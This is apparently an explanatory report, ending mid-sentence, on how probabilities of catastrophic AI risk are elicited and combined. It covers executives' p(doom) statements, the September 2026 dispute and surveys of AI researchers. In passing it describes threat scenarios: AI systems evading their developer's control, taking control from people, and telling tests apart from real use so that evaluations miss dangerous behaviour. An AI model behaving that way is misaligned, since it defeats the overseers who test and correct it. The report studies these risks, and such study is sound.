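# Eliciting expert and executive judgements of catastrophic AI risk

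## Why catastrophic AI risk is estimated by judgement, and the terms used

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes a disaster or helps someone cause one. The scenarios most often discussed are an attacker using an AI model to make a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack, and a system that its operators can no longer control. Laws and voluntary commitments in Europe, California and elsewhere now call on the companies that build the most capable models to assess such risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that these laws and commitments mostly do not specify a method. In practice, much of the assessment comes from asking people what they think.

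Elicitation is the technical term for getting a person to state a belief in a form others can use, usually a probability or a range. In a structured expert elicitation, the organisers follow a fixed written procedure for choosing experts, asking questions and combining the answers. The least structured version is asking someone for their "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

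Relying on judgement is normal in risk assessment. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* assumes that all but the most standard assessments will need some expert judgements of probability. Food safety panels usually have measurements to use as well, but there is much less data on AI catastrophes.

### Why past frequencies do not settle the question

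An insurer prices a car policy by counting accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call that set of similar cases a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction by AI has none. People have tried substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but these don't help predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. AI also lacks a known relationship between the severity of an event and its frequency, which astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from an impact's energy to its frequency.

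In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used reference classes to estimate a starting probability of extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (a system that can match people at most intellectual work). His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the classes he used and how he combined them. He takes this as a non-speculative reason for concern, and also as a reason to doubt that extinction is more likely than not. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but a range that wide leaves most of the current disagreement unresolved.

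The 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues saw several obstacles to extrapolating catastrophic risk from smaller AI incidents. Reporting is selective. Records of incidents often don't show which AI capability mattered, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't note AI's part. The baseline is also disappearing, because once most attackers use AI, nobody can observe what they would have managed without it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also find little data on harm that anyone can tie directly to AI. They allow a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks puts a ceiling on the risk so far.

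AI changes so quickly that incident records soon go out of date. A road accident record from 2023 still describes today's drivers fairly well, but an AI incident record from 2023 describes models that hardly anyone uses now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

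Developers do have plenty of test results. They run their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and many of their safety policies prescribe precautions once a model passes some level of capability. But a capability is a source of risk, and measuring it gives little indication of how large the harm would be. A model may score highly in a hacking test, but a blackout would also depend on an attacker's motive, the target and the target's defences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, because proof that a system can do a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt it.

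According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice. They can also miss dangerous behaviour, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. So even a developer with excellent test results needs someone to judge what the results imply outside the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts, in turn, struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from.

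### Subjective probability and calibration

The surgeon who performed the first heart transplant gave the patient a 70% chance of survival, an example that Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* takes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. There were no earlier operations to count, so the 70% made sense as a subjective probability rather than a frequency. It expressed how strongly the surgeon believed the patient would survive, given what the surgeon knew.

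*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing such figures with coins and dice, where everyone agrees on the meaning. A person who puts a catastrophe at 3% should expect it about as much as drawing a red ball from a bag with 3 red balls and 97 white ones. Two people can give different figures from the same evidence without either having miscounted. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks and wrote that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

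A subjective probability should still change with evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose someone starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then sees a test result that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty should happen. Calibration is a useful but incomplete check. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one 50% is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster who gave 80% to the five that happened and 20% to the five that did not was closer on every event but is worse calibrated, because all the events given 80% happened and none of those given 20% did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mentions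 this as a reason some philosophers distrust calibration as a measure of belief.

Testing whether catastrophes that a person rates at "one in a thousand" happen that often would take thousands of comparable events, and nobody has them. A good record of forecasting elections is not a substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the usual scoring systems barely penalise a forecaster who greatly overstates the probability of very rare events. They conclude that subjective probabilities of extinction are "feelings dressed up as numbers", and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better explanation than a guess.

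That objection is strong against anyone who cites a bare p(doom) as if it were a measurement, but weaker against asking for numbers at all. Murray and colleagues note that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong, unlike a prediction of ten times more damage. Someone who makes a decision about a risk without naming a probability is also still acting as though it were high or low. The danger is that people give a figure extra weight merely because it is a figure, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call quantitative bias in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

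### Risk, and how bad a catastrophe has to be

In ordinary speech "risk" often means probability alone. Safety engineers also count the size of the harm, and Murray and colleagues write the calculation as a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of the triggering event × probability that the whole chain of events follows × harm if it does

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 200 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, and each success causes $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. One attempt a year with a 0.1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage has the same expected loss. Most people would not treat these two situations alike, so a risk model should also report the chance that damage exceeds a given level.

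A question about "catastrophe" fixes the level of harm in advance and asks only for a probability. The answer depends on the threshold for catastrophe, and there is no agreed threshold. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the lowest one discussed here. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers a risk of contributing to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people in a single incident. Summaries often shorten this to 50 deaths, which is a higher threshold. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. Saeri and colleagues set their threshold at more than 1 million deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about the death of more than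 a tenth of humanity, and separately about extinction.

| Threshold | Who uses it | What else qualifies | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | California's SB 53 | More than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident, no end date |
| More than 1 million deaths | Saeri and colleagues | More than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
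| More than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people | The 2022 tournament | Nothing else | Deaths within five years, with forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | The 2022 tournament | Nothing else | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

The death thresholds in these rows differ enormously. A million deaths is 20,000 times the Californian figure, and a tenth of humanity is some 800 times larger still. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the 10% test, since Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades to do so. The word "or" also matters, because a single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion, so a respondent thinking of money is judging a much lower threshold than one thinking of deaths.

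Estimates depend on how severe an outcome the question specifies. The AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction. The superforecasters, who are generalists with highly accurate records in earlier tournaments, gave 2.13% and 0.38%. A headline that reports "the risk of AI catastrophe" without the threshold and the date could therefore be wrong by a factor of four or more because of its wording alone.

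### Who answers, and what can go wrong

An expert is someone who knows the subject. An executive decides what a company does and has an interest in how its risks are judged. Several heads of AI companies are both, having begun as researchers, but the two roles give different reasons to believe what a person says.

Expertise in AI also covers only part of what a forecast of catastrophe requires. Someone who trains language models may know very little about how epidemics spread or how armies respond to cyberattacks. Experts also have interests of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which would raise the risk estimates in surveys of researchers.

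Executives may have seen unreleased models and internal test results, so their judgements can reflect information that nobody outside has. But they also work under commercial pressure to put speed ahead of caution, and they gain from keeping important information private. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted placed the heaviest responsibility on developers and governing bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. The direction of executives' bias is unclear, so marking all their estimates up a little would not correct it. An executive might give a low number to help keep regulators away, or a high one to advertise how powerful the product is. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere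 personal probability would be hard to challenge under that rule.

Some errors of judgement recur often enough to have names:

- Overconfidence is holding a belief with more certainty than the evidence warrants, for instance by giving a range so narrow that the true value falls outside it.
- Anchoring is starting from some first number and adjusting too little away from it.
- Availability is judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind.
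- Conformity is moving towards the group's view, or a senior colleague's, without new evidence.
- Motivated reasoning is weighing the evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants.

Vivid accidents are the textbook cause of availability bias, but Touzet and colleagues note that a much-discussed theoretical risk can have the same effect, which seems the more likely problem for AI. A remedy for one bias can also worsen another. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, found that workshop discussion led overconfident experts to widen their ranges. But discussion can also lead experts to conform. Delphi studies, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds, and the related IDEA protocol try to get the benefit of discussion without the conformity.

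### Combining the answers

Suppose five people estimate the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. This spread is realistic, since in the 2022 tournament a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

The mean of the five answers is 13.2%, and the median, the middle answer, is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 3.5%.

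First, turn each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

| Probability | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001001 |
| 1% | 0.010101 |
| 5% | 0.052632 |
| 10% | 0.111111 |
| 50% | 1 |

The second step is to multiply the five odds together, which gives about 0.0000000591, and take the fifth root, because there are five people. The result is 0.0358, or odds of roughly 1 to 28. The third step is to turn the odds back into a probability, which is 0.0358 ÷ 1.0358 = 3.46%.

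The same five answers therefore give a group estimate of 13% using the mean, 5% using the median, or 3.5% using the geometric mean of odds. The methods differ in how much each answer affects the result. The person at 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points. If the lowest answer drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean barely moves (13.22% to 13.20%) and the median does not change, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 2.2%. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four answers were.

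The best way to combine estimates depends on why people disagree. If each person holds a different piece of the evidence, a confident low answer may reflect real knowledge, and the geometric mean of odds gives it more weight than the plain mean does. When Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods in 2014, on 69 geopolitical questions with some 1,300 forecasters, the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain mean, using the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. If exactly one of them is right and each is equally likely to be the one, a listener should say 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that taking the median improved on individual accuracy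 by roughly one standard deviation in the 2022 tournament. The 2014 and 2022 results both come from questions that have since been resolved, so they cannot show which method is best for estimating the risk of extinction. No method of averaging removes a bias that everyone in the group shares.

Many organisations rate each risk by bands of likelihood and severity and never ask for a probability. The grid they use is called a risk matrix, or a heat map when it is coloured from green to red. The ratings usually go into a risk register, a maintained list of risks with their controls, owners and review dates.

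## What AI company leaders and other executives have said about the risk

The heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology might kill everyone. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, and most of the estimates executives have given were answers to journalists and podcast hosts who asked for their p(doom).

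### The numbers

The best-known figure is Amodei's. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at an Axios summit in Washington in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". "Really, really badly" is vaguer than extinction, and he set no date. The two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for anything in between. He was probably giving a rough impression rather than a calculated estimate.

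Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the risk that AI destroys the world "as high as 20%". That is an upper limit, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports it as "around 20%", a central estimate.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has avoided giving any number for the risk. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic, because a higher risk makes humanity more likely to rally to prevent the catastrophe. He was distinguishing the risk before people respond from the risk after they do.

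Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, was blunter about not knowing. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, quotes her as saying in August 2026 that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more would be a guess. This is honest, but it rules out very little, since "not zero" includes even a one-in-a-billion chance.

Reports often set these figures beside those of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak openly about AI's dangers. His usual figure is 10% to 20%, but the outcome it refers to varies. Royle gives it as the chance of extinction within three decades. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* covers an interview in which Hinton gave it as the chance that AI systems take control from people and called it a "wild guess". He has also told CNN that anybody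 who gives such probabilities is just reporting a gut feeling.

| Speaker | When and where | Outcome | Figure | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Reported in 2025 | AI destroys the world | Up to 20% | Not given |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Podcast, 2025 | "p(doom) scenarios" | None ("pretty high" before people respond) | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Axios summit, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Not given |
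| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | Fortune interview, August 2026 | Human extinction | "Not zero" | Not given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Post on X, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within a decade |

Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. His row is the only one with a definite outcome, a number and a deadline. Ranking the other statements against his, or against each other, would require guessing what the speakers meant.

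The guesses make a large difference. Humans could lose control to AI without going extinct. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of extinction at around 25% if AI does take over. At that rate, Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of a takeover implies a 2.5% to 5% chance of extinction. The time period matters about as much. A 20% risk spread evenly over three decades is about 7% per decade, which is below Hubinger's figure even though 20% looks twice as high.

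The estimates are not independent. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he says 10% to 20% to take account of people he knows who think the risk is lower. Averaging his public figure with Musk's and Amodei's may therefore count some opinions twice.

### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press but express fear in private. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his own figure of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within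 days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Much of the coverage left out Hubinger's next post. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about a superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves. So his 10% is mostly a forecast about systems that nobody has built. It depends on how soon somebody builds them and what safety researchers have learned by then.

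Coxon's and Marks's claims about what other people believe are hearsay, though from well-placed witnesses. If Coxon is right, executives' public estimates of the risk are lower than their private ones. But neither he nor Marks named anyone or gave a count. An anonymous poll inside the companies would be much better evidence. The closest thing is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The letter shows that concern is widespread, but not what probability the signatories had in mind.

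Axios suggests that the uproar arose partly because 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, while most people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Hinton used the figure in both senses in a BBC interview that month. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he found 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, but also said that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

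According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He said that "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice, and that separating the paths the world might take is more illuminating than giving a single number. In his view, the risk is very low on the right path but could be higher than 10% on the wrong one.

This replaces an overall probability with two conditional forecasts, each of which assumes that something else happens first. Suppose the risk is 2% on a good path and 40% on a bad one (Amodei gave no such figures). If the two paths are equally likely, the overall risk is 21%. If the good path has a 90% chance, it is 5.8%. Two people who agree on the risk of each path could therefore give overall estimates that differ by a factor of almost four because one of them trusts governments and companies more.

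Conditional forecasts are more useful to anyone choosing a policy, since they show what the choice would change. They are also easier to defend afterwards, because a forecaster can always say that the world took the other path. Amodei's version is also convenient for Anthropic, because it gives the company an argument to keep building. He wants the industry to slow down, but he believes that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology and raise the risk again.

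### Two polls of leaders

In a poll, every respondent answers the same question. The organisers of the Yale CEO Summit polled 119 chief executives at an online meeting in June 2023, and the result was reported around the world as "42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, breaks down the 42%: 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, and 8% said it could do so within five. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

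Few of the respondents built AI. CNN's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* lists the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom among the respondents. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor whose institute held the event, called the findings "pretty dark and alarming".

The phrase "has the potential to" doesn't specify a probability. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can truthfully say yes, and so can someone who thinks it is one in two. The percentages convert to about 50 people who said yes and 69 who said no. If every no meant zero, the average probability among respondents was 0.04% if every yes meant 0.1%, and 21% if every yes meant 50%. The poll results are consistent with either average, or any in between. The 42% is the share of executives who agreed with a statement, and it can't be converted into an estimate of the risk.

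The answer options were also flawed. None suited chief executives who expected no disaster for thirty years but worried about one after that, or those who thought extinction impossible but were seriously worried about AI for other reasons. The result is best read as a record of the mood among American business leaders about six months after ChatGPT came out.

A February 2026 survey asked leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They were about to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of that field. Of those who answered, 59 agreed to let the organisers publish their responses. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The mean is higher than the median because some respondents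 were very pessimistic, with nine giving 70% or more.

These people chose to work on existential risk, which people who think the risk negligible seldom do. The organisers then invited them, and they agreed to publication. The organisers acknowledge that this selection skews the sample. One critic guessed that the circle of invitees represents only about 30% of the thinking on these risks, and objected that some attendees had read memos promoting particular priorities before they answered. An organiser partly agreed about the invitees but thought the memos had only a small effect. The selection may also have left out some pessimists, since critics thought the meeting might under-represent several groups, including campaigners for a pause in AI development. The median of 25% therefore summarises the views of one professional community fairly, but it is a poor estimate of what informed people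 in general believe.

Respondents also read the question differently. It doesn't mention AI, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The word "disempowerment" caused more confusion. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they did not think was necessarily bad. Another would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. The 25% covers all of these readings, so comparing it with Hubinger's 10% doesn't show how much more worried the safety community is than he is.

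### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play it down

Many people suspect that AI companies raise alarm because it helps their business. Alarm advertises the product to investors, and a frightened government may write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse both Anthropic and OpenAI of this. The September dispute added to their suspicion because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, as saying that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing".

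The charge dates back to at least July 2025, when Amodei used a podcast appearance to defend himself in a long-running quarrel with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, over Amodei's motives (Fortune, 2025).

Altman's record gives the critics some evidence. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI then raised money and hired researchers as an organisation devoted to safe AI. By September 2024 it was a commercial success, and Altman published an essay on the future of AI that did not mention extinction. A cynic would say that he dropped the fear once it was no longer useful. He may also have changed his mind as he watched the technology develop, or he may have believed the warning in 2015 and later had investors to reassure. By September 2026 he was warning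 of the danger again and agreeing with Amodei that the industry must pace itself.

One reply to the critics is that most of the technology bosses with the largest fortunes at stake have played down the risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AI reaching human level, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia can sell chips and Microsoft can sell software whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence, while a young AI laboratory needs investors who do. A better reply is that in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on frontier AI. A company can call for regulation in general and oppose every actual bill, but that would make little sense if it were trying to capture the regulator.

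There is also evidence of pressure to play down the risk. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes how Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Amodei said in September 2026 that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, a remark that CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* uses as its headline. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes Hubinger's post as potentially complicating Anthropic's share sale, which suggests that the post was not a planned advertisement.

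444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports Hinton's view that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understand the risks, do not care about them and want the money. If he is right, a chief executive's decision to keep building is not evidence that he thinks the risk is small. Coxon's more charitable explanation of Anthropic's behaviour has the same implication. In Coxon's account, the staff know the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology first.

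Securities law is a third influence on what executives say about risk. A company that wants to sell shares in the United States has to tell investors what could go wrong, and listing a danger makes the company harder to sue for hiding it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) notes that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors of possible human extinction. The risk section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the equivalent section for SpaceX, which owns xAI, took up 38 pages, although Musk has personally put the chance of AI destroying the world as high as 20%.

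Lawyers write such sections to be complete, so their length is weak evidence of what the executives believe. The filing's phrase "could pose" is true at almost any probability, which is the same problem the Yale question has. Anthropic rates the danger from its current models as low in its formal risk reports, but those reports cover a different and much nearer risk than Hubinger's.

Statements deserve the most weight when they involved a personal sacrifice or were made before there was money at stake. Coxon gave up a job, and Altman wrote his 2015 post before he had an AI company to promote. On that evidence, several of the people running or staffing these companies probably believe that AI could cause extinction. The evidence does not show how well they can judge its likelihood.

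### Executives as forecasters

Nobody has tested AI executives' calibration on catastrophes, but researchers have tested other executives' forecasts of US stock market returns, which can be checked every year. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used 40 quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011, in which most respondents were chief financial officers. Each respondent gave a best guess for the S&P 500's return over the next year, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below it, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would exceed it. If respondents were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between their low and high figures 80% of the time.

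Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell within the executives' 80% ranges 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, the ranges contained only 59% of returns. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the historical spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than 42.2 points.

These results call for caution, partly because only 5% to 8% of those invited usually replied. The forecasts are also less independent than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. Ten years of data cover only about ten separate years of stock market returns, including one historic crash. But the comparison of widths doesn't depend on which years the surveys covered, and a Japanese study with 50 years of survey data found that chief executives there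 were similarly miscalibrated. Ben-David and colleagues also found that finance chiefs who gave overly narrow ranges for the market were miscalibrated about their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, though the data could not show that overconfidence was the cause.

In a follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the surveys to 2017 and studied whether executives learn from their misses. The hit rate fell to 24.0% after mid-2011, bringing the overall rate to 31.5%. They also tracked individual executives, who widened their next range after a miss by about 2 percentage points on average, when it needed to be almost 30 points wider. Executives adjusted most after their first miss and had stopped adjusting by the ninth, and those who were most overconfident at the start learned least.

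The finance chiefs were far too sure of their forecasts, but on average they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Their average forecast was a return of about 5.0%, and so was the average actual return. These results therefore give no reason to think that Amodei's 25% is too high or too low. They are a reason to distrust any executive who sounds certain, and to ask for a range as well as a number, which interviewers almost never do.

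In early 2008, the worst quarter in the data and perhaps the most relevant to AI risk, none of the 280 finance chiefs surveyed gave a range wide enough to include the crash that followed. They were forecasting in their own field, had decades of market history to consult and learned each year how their forecasts had turned out. Executives who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no such history or feedback.

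Dated warnings about lesser disasters could provide a little evidence of how accurate these forecasters are. Amodei said in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. Hinton told the Guardian that a "Chernobyl" for AI, such as a worldwide power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system, may come in 2026 or 2027. Because they said only "could" and "may", neither will have been wrong if 2027 ends without such a disaster.

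## Surveys of researchers and the effect of question wording

Since 2016, a research project called AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. Few of them run companies or appear on podcasts, so their answers are a better guide to what ordinary AI researchers believe than the statements of a few executives.

The largest wave went out in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at six leading venues and offered them $50 to complete the survey. About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining recipients (15%) answered. The previous wave, in 2022, covered only two of the six venues and drew 738 responses, a rate of 17%, according to the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

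### What the researchers said about extinction

Each respondent in 2023 was randomly given one of three questions about extinction. The basic version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about this outcome as a result of humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a 100-year limit to the basic question. Every respondent also got a broader question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

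| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the basic question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

News reports have used both the means and the medians, which makes the same survey sound either alarming or fairly calm. The 100-year question has a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% because, as in the summit survey, a minority gave very high answers. Take ten invented answers: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. The two middle answers are both 5%, and the mean is 14.4%, almost half of which comes from the 70% answer.

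The four sets of answers are not quite consistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice as high, and the same thing happened in 2022. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The "extremely bad" question covers more outcomes than extinction and is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, so its answers should be higher, but its mean is the lowest of the four. Respondents had to divide probability between this outcome and four others, which may have reduced the largest answers.

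In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment or some other disaster. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Headlines about a "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstate what respondents reported.

These results are now three years old. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers have probably become more cautious, but the two surveys asked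 different questions, which could explain some of the gap.

### Two ways of asking when

Grace and colleagues tested wording most thoroughly on questions about timing. They asked half the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" version). They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probabilities" version). Both versions give three points per person on a graph of probability against time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves.

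In 2023, the fixed-years group reached a 50% chance after 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group after 17, although a person with settled beliefs would produce the same curve under both versions. The fixed-years version had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the widely reported forecast of 2047. With only one version, they would have reported either 2040 or 2057.

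Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task, even though an occupation seems to be just a bundle of tasks. The wording of the definition may not explain the whole gap. The occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles that "every task" didn't bring to mind. Also, only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

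The respondents were professional researchers who use numbers every day, so technical training evidently doesn't make people immune to wording.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

Question wording had a far larger effect in a survey of college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 existential-risk tournament. When asked for the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5%. Another version of the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X", after giving examples of rare events such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. The median was then about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

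The two versions differed in both the format of the answer and the presence of examples. Separating the two effects would take four groups, and the institute had only two:

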